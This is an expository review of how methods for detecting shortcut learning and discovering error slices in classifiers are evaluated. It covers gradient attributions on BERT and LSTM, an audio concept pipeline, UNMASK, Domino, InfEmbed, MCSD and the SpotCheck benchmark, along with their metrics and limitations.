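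Both types of network represent each token as a list of numbers, so the gradient for a token is also a list. The simplest method scores each token by the overall size (L2 norm) of its gradient. "Gradient times input" multiplies the gradient by the token's own numbers, entry by entry, and adds up the results. Integrated gradients works as it does for images, but its path starts from a blank text. LIME hides random sets of tokens and fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from the tokens that remain.

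The table shows the precision of one version of each method. Each cell lists the values for a single token, a token in context and an ordered pair.

| Model and method | Short reviews | Long reviews | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, gradient length | 0.95; 0.50; 0.51 | 1.00; 0.50; 0.52 | 0.37; 0.54; 0.56 |
| LSTM, gradient times input | 1.00; 0.76; 0.92 | 1.00; 0.35; 0.81 | 1.00; 0.68; 0.88 |
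| LSTM, integrated gradients | 1.00; 0.72; 0.83 | 0.99; 0.67; 0.80 | 1.00; 0.95; 0.95 |
| LSTM, LIME | 1.00; 0.84; 0.85 | 1.00; 0.66; 0.80 | 1.00; 0.85; 0.66 |
| BERT, gradient length | 0.99; 0.99; 1.00 | 0.99; 0.87; 0.96 | 0.99; 0.99; 1.00 |
| BERT, gradient times input | 0.29; 0.58; 0.31 | 0.59; 0.35; 0.50 | 0.41; 0.43; 0.47 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 0.71; 0.58; 0.71 | 0.99; 0.62; 0.61 | 0.69; 0.50; 0.47 |
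| BERT, LIME | 0.98; 0.88; 0.77 | 0.99; 0.77; 0.71 | 1.00; 0.59; 0.78 |

For BERT, the length of the gradient works best on all two-token shortcuts. For the LSTM, it finds only about half of the tokens in such shortcuts, and no method is consistently best. Gradient times input finds all single-token shortcuts in the LSTM, but its precision falls to 0.35 for a token in context in long reviews, a weakness that testing only single tokens would have missed.

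Even when a method's precision is fairly high, a user can still have to search far down its ranking. LIME found 77% of the tokens for BERT with the token-in-context shortcut in long reviews, but a user would have had to read down to rank 97 on average to find both tokens.

Some of the poor results for BERT may come from the sign of the scores. Averaging the numbers in the gradient, instead of taking its length, can give negative scores, and a strongly negative token ends up at the bottom of the ranking. On single tokens in long reviews, this version had a precision of 0.41 and a mean rank of 132. These reviews have roughly 200 to 240 tokens, so if the shortcut token came first in 41% of them and last in the rest, its mean rank would be between 118 and 142. The method may well single out the right token but often give it the wrong sign. If so, an engineer who looked at both ends of the ranking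 would find it, but Bastings and colleagues did not score both ends.

The precision of integrated gradients also depends on where its path starts. For single-token cues in short reviews, its precision on BERT was 0.29 when the path started from zeros and 0.71 when it started from a text of mask tokens, which stand for hidden words. Starting from padding tokens, which normally fill up short texts, gave 0.79 on short reviews but 0.28 on long ones. An engineer can't choose between these versions by testing them on her own model, because she doesn't know which shortcuts it uses. She could plant a shortcut of the kind she suspects in a copy of her training data, train a model on it, and use the method that finds the shortcut.

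Bastings and colleagues also use such details to explain why Pezeshkpour and colleagues, in a study from about the same time, found single-token shortcuts in short reviews only 12–13% of the time. That study averaged the gradients. But the averaged gradient scored 0.41 to 0.43 on the same kind of test in Bastings and colleagues' own experiments, so averaging probably explains only part of the gap.

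### Limits of a perfect ranking

The near-perfect results for BERT don't show how often the method raises false alarms. Bastings and colleagues trained models without the shortcut but did not report how the methods rank the inserted tokens in those models. The gradient might rank a strange token highest even when the model ignores it, just as the hospital tag stood out in the heatmaps of normal image models. Each result also comes from a single trained model.

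The test is also easier for the tools than practice is, because every test text contains the shortcut. Even if a tool ranks "zeroa" and "onea" at the top, the user would have to compare several texts to work out that their order matters. Filippova and Ebert propose combining the scores from many texts to help developers notice such patterns.

Disagreements between methods are hard to settle without an inserted cue. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) shows attributions for negative film reviews without the study's planted shortcut. In a review with the rating 4/10, one method scored "10" highest, while LIME scored "vampire" highest. Ratings are a plausible natural cue, but the two rankings alone don't show which token the model used.

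### From sound segments to named concepts

A ranking leaves the user to work out what the highlighted parts have in common. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, automate that step for sound recordings. Their pipeline has five steps:

1. It divides a recording into segments of 100 milliseconds, silences different combinations of them and records how the classifier's output changes. A second model learns from these results how important each segment is.
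2. It keeps roughly the most important 10% of the recording and silences the rest.
3. Six audio-language models, which take sound as input and produce text, each describe what remains.
4. For each of the six, a language model reads the descriptions of 30 recordings per class and extracts five concepts. It has to choose concepts that recur within the class and do not appear in other classes.
5. The pipeline reports a concept only if at least three of the six audio-language models led to it.

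To test the pipeline, Bolaños and colleagues paired each of five target sounds with a context sound, such as applause with laughter. They planted this correlation by selecting applause recordings in which people also laughed, rather than by mixing laughter into the recordings. For each pair, they trained one classifier on recordings with the context sound and another on recordings without it. Each dataset had 500 recordings per class, 50 of them for testing.

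A shortcut counted as learned if the classifier did significantly worse on target recordings without the context sound. The performance measure was the average of the share of target recordings that the classifier recognised and the share of other recordings that it kept out of the target class.

| Target and context | Score with context | Score without context | Reported concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
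| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | Laughter, applause |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | Male speech, car engine |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | Speaking, water splashing |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | Bird chirping, continuous sound |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | Dog barking, sneezing, grunting, whimpering |

Four of the five classifiers learned their planted shortcuts, and the pipeline clearly named three of the four. For the fourth, it reported "continuous sound" instead of wind. The fifth, the dog classifier, had not learned to use the clock, and the pipeline did not mention one.

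One of the six audio-language models identified the wind, but the rule that three must agree excluded its answer. The rule is meant to filter out invented sounds, but it does not always do so. For applause, answers from at least three models led to "explosion", which Bolaños and colleagues attribute to a misheard recording.

Whether the bird classifier relied on wind is less certain. The test recordings with wind are not the same ones as those without, and they may be easier to classify. Even the bird classifier trained without wind scored higher on the recordings with wind (0.845) than on those without (0.762). That difference is about half as large as the drop that counts as evidence of the shortcut, although it could be chance with so few test recordings. The vague concept might therefore reflect the classifier's weak reliance on wind as well as a poor description.

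### Four shortcuts and one real control

The sample is very small. Three successes in four attempts give a standard 95% confidence interval of 19% to 99% for the recovery rate. If "continuous sound" counts as a success, the recovery rate is four out of four, but the lower limit is still only 40%. Bolaños and colleagues also tried 12 combinations of settings and report the main results for one without explaining why they chose it.

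The pipeline reportedly raised no false alarms on the six classifiers that had not learned a shortcut. But five of these were trained on recordings without the context sound, and their explanations appear to come from such recordings too, so the pipeline had little chance of reporting that sound by mistake. A stricter control would generate explanations for the normal applause classifier from recordings with laughter. Only the dog classifier comes close to such a control, because its recordings contained clocks that it had not learned to use.

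The scoring rule is also lenient towards other wrong reports. A normal classifier passes if the reported concepts include its target sound, whatever else they include. For the normal applause classifier, the pipeline also reported "beep", "crowd noise" and "explosion". Crowd-related labels applied to 21 of the 30 applause recordings. Bolaños and colleagues count the crowd noise report as a strength, since the pipeline can reveal shortcuts that nobody planted. But they did not check whether the classifier relied on crowd noise, so the report could be a discovery or a false alarm.

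### Cues proposed as executable tests

Bolaños and colleagues start with what the classifier responds to and then describe it in words. In *UNMASK*, by Ravuru and Srivastava, a language model first proposes cues in words, and later steps check whether the classifier relies on them. The main task is to decide whether one sentence, the premise, implies or contradicts another, the hypothesis, or does neither.

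The proposing model, GPT-4o, reads 5,000 training examples without their labels, in batches of 40. For each batch it suggests up to five superficial patterns and writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any example. One pattern is that the hypothesis contains a word like "no", "never" or "not". A second language model checks whether the code matches the pattern's description.

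The statistical selection on split data then keeps patterns associated with a label, such as negation words, which are more common in contradictions. Removing duplicates and faulty code left 172 of 625 suggestions, and Ravuru and Srivastava kept the ten that scored highest in the selection.

To test whether a classifier relies on negations, the pipeline first checks whether the classifier predicts "contradiction" unusually often for examples that contain a negation but have a different correct label. GPT-4o then rewrites examples to remove the negation while preserving the correct label. Code confirms that the negation is gone, and another language model labels the new text without seeing the intended answer. If the classifier's average probability for "contradiction" falls by more than three percentage points and the drop is statistically significant, the pipeline counts negation as a shortcut.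 Removing negations lowered BERT's probability for "contradiction" by 7.9 points.

By this standard, BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns, and RoBERTa, a similar model with more prior training, relied on six. Ravuru and Srivastava did not plant any cues, so these numbers are not recovery rates. They chose these classifiers because earlier research had established some of their shortcuts, including negation and the number of words the two sentences share, both of which the pipeline found.

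The rewritten examples provide direct evidence of reliance. A human reviewer found that 94 of 100 accepted edits preserved the correct label. However, one edit often removes several patterns at once, so the measured effect may be larger than any single pattern's effect. A rejected pattern may also still be harmful. The pattern rejected for both classifiers lowered the probability by 7.4 points on average, but with only 27 usable examples, the test had about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of the size observed for BERT.

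### False alarms without planted cues

Ravuru and Srivastava used film reviews to check for false alarms. The first stages selected words such as "terrible" and "excellent" as suspected shortcuts, although these words express the sentiment that the classifier should detect. The test with rewritten examples rejected all 13 patterns that had enough examples to test, five in short reviews and eight in long ones. This is encouraging, but each dataset had only one training run. The classifier may also still rely on these words, since a review that remains negative after the edit usually has other negative wording.

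The same safeguard did not work for toxic comments. The pipeline confirmed ten patterns as shortcuts, and the one with the largest effect was insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". The classifier responds to these words, but insults are meaningful evidence of toxicity. The rewritten examples measure how much the classifier relies on a pattern, and a person still has to judge whether it is wrong to do so.

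Six of the ten patterns contained names of religious, racial or other groups. Together they covered six of the eight identities that people had labeled in the dataset, missing "male" and "female". Six out of eight can't be treated as a recovery rate, because Ravuru and Srivastava did not separately establish that the classifier relied on all eight identities.

### What the proposing model already knows

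A language model's general knowledge helps it propose cues that simple word counts miss. In the toxic comments, the ten words most strongly associated with a label were all insults and included none of the eight identities. Word counts also can't compare two sentences, such as by measuring how many words they share.

That knowledge makes the rediscovery of known shortcuts hard to interpret. Researchers had published work on negation and word overlap in this dataset years before GPT-4o existed, so the model may have remembered these shortcuts. The instructions also helped. They list the properties that the code may check and give word overlap and length ratios as examples, and both kinds of pattern are among the final ten. The proposing model was not told that these were the answers, but the test was not strictly blind. When Ravuru and Srivastava repeated the search with a different language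 model, it found the same main kinds of shortcut, but it had the same instructions and probably similar knowledge.

Some evidence suggests that the proposals go beyond textbook examples. In one section of a dataset of preferred and rejected chatbot answers, the pipeline found that preferred answers were more likely to name a Harry Potter house. Ravuru and Srivastava did not test whether any model relied on this pattern.

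A test with planted shortcuts could show whether a tool finds them by searching or recalls them from memory. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) introduces a benchmark for systems that propose hypotheses about tables of data, with 351 relationships planted in the data rather than in trained classifiers. It keeps realistic variable names but generates new relationships between the variables, so general knowledge is not enough to find them. The made-up tokens of Bastings and colleagues would suit a test of *UNMASK*, because the proposing model would have no prior information about what they mean.

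It would probably find only some of these shortcuts. About a sixth of the training texts for a single-token shortcut contain #0 or #1, so a batch of 40 would include six or seven such texts. The proposing model would have a good chance of picking out the token, and the statistical test would confirm the association. An ordered pair would be harder to find. The two orders are equally common, so texts with both tokens are equally likely to have either label, and the pattern "contains zeroa and onea" would fail the statistical test. Only a proposal about their order would pass, and a model that isn't given the labels would be unlikely to suggest one.

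The method is also likely to miss rare cues, because the instructions ask for patterns that appear in at least a few examples of a batch. A token in 1% of the texts would appear three or more times in only about one of the 125 batches. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that the method cannot find cues that no line of code can capture, such as the style or topic of a text. In one section of the chatbot data, none of 95 proposed patterns passed, and they could not tell whether the section contained no cues or only cues that the patterns could not express.

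The audio pipeline depends less on a language model's suggestions, because the classifier's responses determine which segments are described. If the description is vague, as with the wind, the user can still listen to the segment. Domino likewise describes its slices in words but still gives the user a group of images to inspect. If *UNMASK* never proposes a cue, the user has no comparable examples to check.

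## Domino and 1,235 tests of slice discovery

Shortcuts also show up in the mistakes a model makes. Some models trained to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays learned to look for chest drains, the tubes used to treat the condition. Such a model often misses a collapsed lung in a patient without a drain, who may not have been treated yet. It may also report a collapsed lung in a patient with a drain but healthy lungs. An engineer who saw the missed cases side by side might notice that none of the patients had a drain.

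Slice discovery methods try to group such cases automatically. In *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino* (2022), Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues explain one of these methods, Domino, and the benchmark they built to test it. They trained models to do badly on slices they had chosen, so they could count how often a method misses one.

### Three ways to plant a slice

Each test, or setting, consists of a labeled dataset, a model and a record of which examples belong to the planted slice. The team used four sources of data:

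- CelebA has over 200,000 photographs of celebrities, with labels for 40 attributes such as glasses.
- ImageNet has 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, which form a hierarchy.
- MIMIC-CXR has 377,110 chest X-rays, with labels for 14 conditions.
- The EEG data are 12-second recordings of brain activity, used to detect seizures.

The settings cover three types of slice, which the team chose after surveying faults that other researchers had found in real models:

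- **Rare slice:** a subclass makes up only 1 to 10% of its class.
- **Correlation slice:** the label correlates with another attribute, with a coefficient between 0.2 and 0.8. The slice consists of examples that break the pattern, such as collapsed lungs without drains.
- **Noisy-label slice:** 1 to 30% of the labels in a subclass are wrong.

Correlation slices are the closest to planted shortcuts. In one example, Eyuboglu and colleagues trained a model to detect neckties. They selected photographs, without editing them, so that ties and glasses usually appeared together, with a correlation of 0.8. The model correctly classified 99.1% of all people without ties, but only about half of the people without ties who wore glasses.

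The table shows the number of trained models for each type of data and slice.

| Data | Rare | Correlation | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 177 | 520 | 287 |
| Chest X-rays | 15 | 176 | 30 |
| EEG | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The correlations are imperfect, unlike the hospital tag's correlation in the hand X-rays, so the data always include some people who wear glasses but no tie. The method can then group the model's mistakes on these people.

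The team kept a trained model only if its accuracy was more than 10 percentage points lower on the planted slices than elsewhere. This condition is weaker evidence of a shortcut than the spurious score, because it does not test whether adding glasses to a photograph changes the prediction. The lower accuracy could have another cause, although reliance on glasses is the obvious explanation when the mistakes follow the planted correlation.

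### Why a miss is ambiguous

A trained model may have faults besides the planted slice. If the necktie model also did badly on dark photographs and Domino returned those instead, Domino would have found a real fault, but the benchmark would count it as a miss.

To avoid this problem, the team also created 1,603 settings with simulated models. For each example, a program draws a prediction at random without using the image, with a higher chance of error inside the planted slice. In the settings with photographs, the predictions are correct for 40% of the examples in the slice and 75% of the others. Because the errors outside the slice are random, there is probably no other coherent slice to find.

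Domino often scored higher on the simulated models than on the trained ones. *Domino*, the paper that introduced the method, offers two explanations. Trained models may have unlabeled faults that compete with the planted one, and their accuracy usually drops less inside the planted slice. Both differences are present at once, so the higher scores do not show how often Domino missed the planted fault in a trained model but found another.

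Simulated models are also limited as tests of shortcut discovery because they reproduce a pattern of mistakes that a shortcut could cause without relying on any cue. They have no internal activations, so researchers cannot use them to test methods that need activations.

### How Domino groups and names mistakes

Domino works in three steps and does not receive the slice labels.

Domino uses a separate network to turn each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar images have similar numbers. For photographs, this network is CLIP, which learned from 400 million pairs of images and texts. CLIP places texts in the same space as images, so the embedding of a man with glasses should be close to that of the phrase "a man with glasses". For X-rays and EEG recordings, Domino's developers trained similar networks on the data and the matching physicians' reports.

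**Slicing.** Domino then fits a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of several slices. Each slice has a size, a typical embedding with some spread around it, a distribution of correct labels and a distribution of the classifier's predictions. The fitting procedure looks for the slices that make the observed data most probable, by maximising this log-likelihood:

ℓ = Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) × P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) × P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ × P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ

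Here P(Sⱼ) is the share of images in slice *j*, zᵢ is the embedding of image *i*, yᵢ is its correct label and ŷᵢ is the classifier's prediction. The weight γ sets how much the label and the prediction count relative to the embedding.

Suppose the necktie model wrongly detects a tie on a woman with glasses. In slice A, 90% of people have no tie, but the model predicts a tie for 90% of all people in the slice. In slice B, both shares are 50%. The joint probability of her label and prediction is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 in slice A and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in slice B. With γ = 1, they favour slice A by about 3 to 1. With γ = 10, the value in the benchmark, they favour it by about 127,000 to 1. A weight this large is plausible because an embedding can have 128 numbers even after Domino compresses it, and their combined effect could otherwise outweigh the label and the prediction.

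With γ = 0, Domino would group images only by what they show. A high value makes Domino more likely to find mistakes, but the images in a slice may have little in common. The team advises users to lower γ if the slices look incoherent and to raise it if the model does well on them. The team used γ = 20 for the necktie example, so the right value seems to depend on the task.

Domino fits 25 slices and returns those with the largest gaps between labels and predictions. Slice A has a large gap because only 10% of its people wear ties and the model predicts ties for 90%. A slice with equal numbers of missed ties and falsely predicted ties would have no gap, because the two kinds of mistake cancel out. To help keep them in separate slices, Domino starts each slice with examples that mostly share the same label and prediction.

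To name a slice, Domino averages the slice's embeddings and subtracts the average embedding of its most common class. For slice A, this removes what is typical of people without ties and should leave what sets the slice apart, such as glasses. Domino then picks the phrase whose embedding best matches the remainder. For CelebA, it chooses from 10,000 phrases that a language model produced from templates, and for ImageNet, from the 10,000 most frequent words in the English Wikipedia. It can name a cue only if the list contains a suitable phrase.

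### Precision-at-10 and an unstated threshold

The benchmark scores a method by its precision-at-10, the share of the ten highest-ranked examples in a discovered slice that belong to the planted slice. If the method returns several slices, only the best match counts. Suppose Domino returns five slices for the necktie model. If seven of the top ten people in one slice wear glasses but no tie, and no other slice has more than two such people in its top ten, the score is 0.7. An engineer would still have to work out which of the five slices to investigate.

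The score also needs a baseline. If half of the people wear ties, half wear glasses and the correlation is 0.2, 20% of all people wear glasses but no tie, so ten randomly chosen photographs would score 0.2 on average. At a correlation of 0.8, they would score 0.05. The team's own experiments also suggest that a low score is easy to get. On simulated models with photographs, Domino's mixture model scored 0.57 with CLIP embeddings and about 0.34 with embeddings from an untrained network.

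Domino "accurately identifies" 36% of the 1,235 slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. *Domino* formally defines success as precision above a threshold β for every planted slice in a setting, but gives no value for β. In the necktie example, all of the top ten people wore glasses and no tie. Eyuboglu and colleagues call this a success, but do not give the minimum number that would count as one.

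The recovery rate can vary a lot with the missing threshold. Suppose ten slices have precision scores of 1.0, 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0. Their mean precision is 0.56, but the recovery rate is 30% if a slice must score above 0.8 and 60% if it must score above 0.5. A recovery rate of 36% therefore cannot be converted into a mean precision or compared with one.

The benchmark also does not measure false alarms. Every setting has a planted fault, and Domino returns slices whether or not the model has a systematic problem. When Eyuboglu and colleagues applied Domino to an ordinary ImageNet model that detects cars, it found plausible slices, such as car interiors and racing cars, but also one whose images seemed to have nothing in common. The benchmark does not penalise a method for such extra slices as long as another one matches the planted slice.

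### Correlation slices and the confusion matrix

For shortcuts, the most important comparison is with a simple baseline that returns the examples in each cell of a confusion matrix as a slice, without using embeddings. A confusion matrix counts how often each correct label occurs with each prediction. For the necktie model, the four cells are ties the model detected, ties it missed, people it correctly classified as having no tie, and people on whom it wrongly detected one.

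On correlation slices in photographs, this baseline had higher precision than Domino's mixture model. It also did well on correlation slices in X-rays and EEG recordings. *Domino* suggests that inspecting the confusion matrix may be enough when the correlation is strong. On the rare and noisy-label slices in photographs, Domino's mixture model had a mean precision of 0.64, more than twice that of the next-best method.

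A made-up example shows why the baseline works. Among 1,000 people without ties, 100 wear glasses. The model wrongly detects ties on 50 of those 100 and on 9 of the other 900. Of the 59 mistakes, 50 involve people with glasses, so ten mistakes chosen at random would score about 0.85 on average. When a model relies heavily on one cue, it makes most of its mistakes where that cue is misleading, so a random sample of its mistakes comes mostly from the slice.

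This limits what we can conclude from the 36% about finding shortcuts. Correlation slices make up 706 of the 1,235 settings, and for these a high score may only mean that the method has separated images where the model missed a tie from images where it detected one that wasn't there. An engineer would still have to notice that the errors are related to glasses.

Domino also describes slices in words. For correlation slices in photographs, the correct name or a synonym ranked first in 41.0% of settings and in the top ten in 55.4%. If a model relies on glasses, the word "glasses" is more useful to an engineer than ten well-chosen photographs, so these percentages are arguably closer than precision-at-10 to a recovery rate for shortcuts.

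However, a correct name often came with a poor group of images. Only 45 of the 520 correlation settings with photographs (about 9%) had both the exact name among the top five descriptions and a precision above 0.8 for the top 25 images. This may be because Domino grouped people with glasses regardless of whether they wore ties. It would then name the glasses correctly, although many of the people would not be in the planted slice. Such a group might also form when the model ignores glasses, because people with glasses look alike to CLIP. The team did not measure how often Domino names an attribute that the model does not use.

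The choice of embedding mattered less for shortcuts than the headline result suggests. CLIP scored 9 percentage points higher than BiT, a network trained on images alone, on simulated models with photographs, but the two did not differ on trained models. On trained models, both scored nearly 15 points higher than the classifier's own activations, though this gap was much smaller for correlation slices. *Domino* explains that a model that relies on a cue probably represents the cue in its activations, so a method that uses those activations can find it.

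### Higher precision in later tests

According to Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings*, the team released the 984 models for photographs so others could test new methods on them. Two later methods score higher than Domino on the benchmark.

*Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) introduces InfEmbed, which groups mistakes by their causes in the training data. It estimates the influence of training examples as training point ranking does, and puts test examples with similar influences in the same slice. Unlike Domino, it needs the training data and access to the model's parameters.

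Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, link each image to the ten images with the most similar CLIP embeddings. Their method, MCSD, then selects a small group of images, at most 5% of the data, that has both large errors and many links within the group. It gives each image a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and maximises

Σᵢ wᵢlᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ

where lᵢ is the model's error on image *i*, qᵢⱼ is 1 if image *j* is one of the ten neighbours of image *i* and 0 otherwise, and λ balances the two goals. To find another slice, a user removes the first one from the data and runs the method again.

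The table shows the mean precision-at-10 in photographs. Domino appears twice because each team ran it again.

| Method | Rare | Correlation | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino, in the InfEmbed test | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| InfEmbed | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Domino, in the MCSD test | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| MCSD | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.61 |

On correlation slices, each new method scored 0.10 or 0.11 higher than Domino in the same test. InfEmbed also led Domino by 0.10 on EEG recordings (0.65 against 0.55), but by only 0.02 on chest X-rays (0.62 against 0.60).

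The two new methods cannot be ranked against each other because they were tested differently. Yu and colleagues used the 886 publicly available settings and scored only the planted slice on which each model did worst, because they found that many models with several planted slices did better than average on some of them. For example, a necktie model might fail on people who wear glasses but no tie, yet recognise ties well on people without glasses. Scoring every planted slice could then penalise a method for not reporting a slice that the model handles well.

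So precision has risen, but neither paper reports how many slices its method recovers above a fixed threshold. Domino's 0.36 in the table is a mean precision and resembles the 36% headline figure only by coincidence. *CB-SLICE* (2026) also uses no threshold and averages the precision of the best match over all planted slices. *GH-ESD* (2025), which looks for faults in individual objects within images, notes that measured recall depends on how discovered slices are matched to planted ones, and that earlier studies therefore mainly reported precision.

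The later comparisons also leave out the confusion matrix, the simple baseline that beat Domino's mixture model on correlation slices. Wang and colleagues compared InfEmbed only with Domino on this benchmark, and Yu and colleagues compared MCSD with Domino and two other slice discovery methods. It is therefore unclear whether InfEmbed or MCSD would beat the confusion matrix on correlation slices, which are the most relevant to shortcuts.

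### Checks beyond the benchmark

Yu and colleagues also tried to confirm a slice they had not planted. They trained a model on the full CelebA dataset to recognise blond hair, and the photographs they sampled from MCSD's slice for blond people all showed men. For people without blond hair, the slice consisted of women in vintage-looking photographs. Adding photographs of both kinds to the training data raised accuracy on the model's worst group from 37.8% to 59.8%, while adding the same number of random photographs raised it only to 42.4%. A check like this can show that a slice is worth acting on when no slice was planted. But models trained on this dataset were already well known to do poorly on blond men, and the test does not show which slices MCSD missed.

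InfEmbed's test on hand X-rays is closer to a planted-shortcut evaluation. Wang and colleagues added a tag, stripes or blur to all training images of one age group, mid-puberty, and left the test images unchanged. They searched for slices of at least 25 images on which the model's accuracy was at most 40%. For each cue, the search returned two slices, and the worse one contained mid-puberty images. About 80% of the training images that most increased the errors in that slice carried the cue. This held even for blur, which heatmaps had failed to mark.

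The result is promising, but the test images made discovery easier. They lacked the cue, so a model that relied on it made many mistakes for the method to group. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that InfEmbed can detect only the kinds of error present in the data it searches, and that the user still has to work out which feature of the harmful training images is responsible.

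## SpotCheck and models with several planted blind spots

On Domino's benchmark, a slice that shows a real but unplanted fault scores no better than a meaningless one. Plumb and colleagues built SpotCheck to remove this ambiguity. Its models classify computer-generated drawings of shapes. Because the researchers control every property of each drawing, they can list all of a model's blind spots, the slices on which it does much worse than on other images.

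### Drawings with a complete list of faults

Each drawing has a background and may contain squares, a rectangle, a circle or some text. The model has to detect whether there is a square. Objects can be normal-sized or small, blue or orange, solid or striped, and the background can be white or grey, plain or speckled. In each dataset, six to eight of these features vary at random and the others stay fixed.

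A blind spot is a combination of five to seven feature values, such as a speckled background, an orange striped square and some text. The team gave every training image with that combination the wrong label, so the model learned to miss the squares in those images. Each model has one to three blind spots. The models were about 99% accurate on images outside their blind spots, but their accuracy was close to zero on images inside them.

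Errors outside the planted blind spots are so rare that any unplanted blind spot would have to be very small. One could still exist, because a combination of seven features, each with two equally likely values, describes only 1 in 128 images. But the team also knows how the program generated each image, so the list of planted blind spots is about as complete as such a list can be.

The list also has to be unambiguous. Suppose a model fails on every image that has a circle or a striped square. These failures could be listed as "circles" and "striped squares without circles", or as "striped squares" and "circles without striped squares". Both lists are correct, but a method that returned the second would score zero against the first. Plumb and colleagues avoid this by making any two blind spots in a model differ in the values of at least two features.

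### Scoring three slices against two blind spots

SpotCheck uses four measures:

- **Blind-spot precision** is the share of a returned slice's images that lie in a given blind spot. A slice belongs to a blind spot if this share is at least 0.8.
- **Blind-spot recall** is the share of a blind spot's images that appear in the slices belonging to it, taken together. The method has covered the blind spot if this share is at least 0.8.
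- **Discovery rate** is the share of a model's blind spots that the method covers. It is the recovery rate under SpotCheck's rule.
- **False discovery rate** is the share of returned slices that don't belong to any blind spot.

For a slice *S* and a blind spot *B*, the first two are

precision = |*S* ∩ *B*| / |*S*|

recall = |*U* ∩ *B*| / |*B*|

where *U* contains all images from the slices that belong to *B*, and the bars stand for the number of images.

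Suppose a model has two blind spots, A with 100 test images and B with 50, and a method returns three slices.

| Slice | Images | From A | From B | Highest precision | Belongs to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 48 | 0 | 0.96 | A |
| 2 | 40 | 36 | 0 | 0.90 | A |
| 3 | 50 | 0 | 35 | 0.70 | Neither |

Slices 1 and 2 together contain 84 of the 100 images in A, so the recall for A is 0.84 and the method covers A. Slice 3 contains most of B but too many other images, so it doesn't belong to B, and the recall for B is 0. The discovery rate is 1/2 and the false discovery rate is 1/3. If both thresholds were 0.5, slice 3 would belong to B and cover 70% of it. The same output would then have a discovery rate of 1 and a false discovery rate of 0.

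Domino's precision-at-10 metric does not measure recall, so a method can score well with a slice that is too narrow. Plumb and colleagues point to an example from the Domino paper in which the planted slice was people with glasses, but the returned images showed men with glasses. A user might wrongly conclude that the model treats men and women differently.

A slice can also exaggerate a fault. If a model recognises 90% of zebras that appear with people, a method that returns only the other 10% makes it look as if the model recognises none. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024), which proposes a way to collect all images that match a description, likewise warns that models often do not perform poorly on the full group of images that a discovered slice suggests.

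Recall is calculated across slices together because a user can combine them. For example, among photographs of ties without people, cats wearing ties formed a separate group in the model's representation. A user who saw that group and the others could still work out what they had in common.

### Why false discoveries need the full list

Calling slice 3 false is safe only because the list of blind spots is complete. On photographs, a similar slice might show a fault that nobody planted. Reports can also be tested without such a list. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) tests each reported behaviour on fresh queries. It calculates how likely the observed number of cases would be if the behaviour were no more common than a chosen baseline, and in one version counts the report as false if that probability is above 5%. This checks the reported behaviours but gives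 no discovery rate, because it leaves out faults that the tool never reported.

SpotCheck's published false discovery rates are lower than those a user might see. Plumb and colleagues count slices only from the top of the ranked list down to the last one needed for the discovery rate. If the method in the example ranked slice 3 last, they would leave it out and report a false discovery rate of 0. They also exclude models for which a method covered no blind spot. The published rate therefore doesn't show how many of ten returned slices would waste an engineer's time.

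### PlaneSpot against three other methods

Plumb and colleagues also introduced their own method, PlaneSpot. For each image of a class, it takes the activations in the classifier's second-to-last layer and compresses them to two coordinates that place similar images close together. It adds the model's confidence as a third coordinate and fits a mixture model, as Domino does, to divide the images into clusters. It then ranks the clusters by error rate multiplied by number of errors, from highest to lowest.

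The team compared it with Domino and two earlier methods, Spotlight and Barlow. Spotlight searches the classifier's activations for compact regions with high error. Barlow fits a decision tree to the features of a second network trained to resist small changes to the image. All four methods received correctly labeled test images with squares, and each could return up to ten slices.

The table shows the averages for 100 models trained on drawings and 65 trained on photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes.

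| Method | Discovery rate, drawings | False discovery rate, drawings | Discovery rate, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 |

On drawings, PlaneSpot had both the highest discovery rate and the lowest false discovery rate. PlaneSpot's developers also designed SpotCheck, so an outside test is useful. Wang and colleagues rebuilt a smaller version of the benchmark with four varying features, and PlaneSpot scored 0.85, close to the original result. Their own method, InfEmbed, scored 0.91, but this is weak evidence that it is better, because the listed uncertainty was 0.09 and its false discovery rate was 0.15, against 0.07 for PlaneSpot.

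### Lower recovery on photographs

In the COCO tests, the models had to detect animals, vehicles or furniture. Broad blind spots covered one kind of object, such as zebras. Narrow ones, such as elephants with people or bicycles without backpacks, also depended on whether a second object was present. The team again used wrong labels to create the blind spots.

Every method did much worse on realistic images than on drawings, even though Plumb and colleagues had lowered both thresholds from 0.8 to 0.5 because they considered the task harder. Lower thresholds can only raise a discovery rate, so PlaneSpot's fall from 0.88 to 0.48 would have been at least as large with the original ones. They warn against taking discovery rates on SpotCheck as estimates for realistic images.

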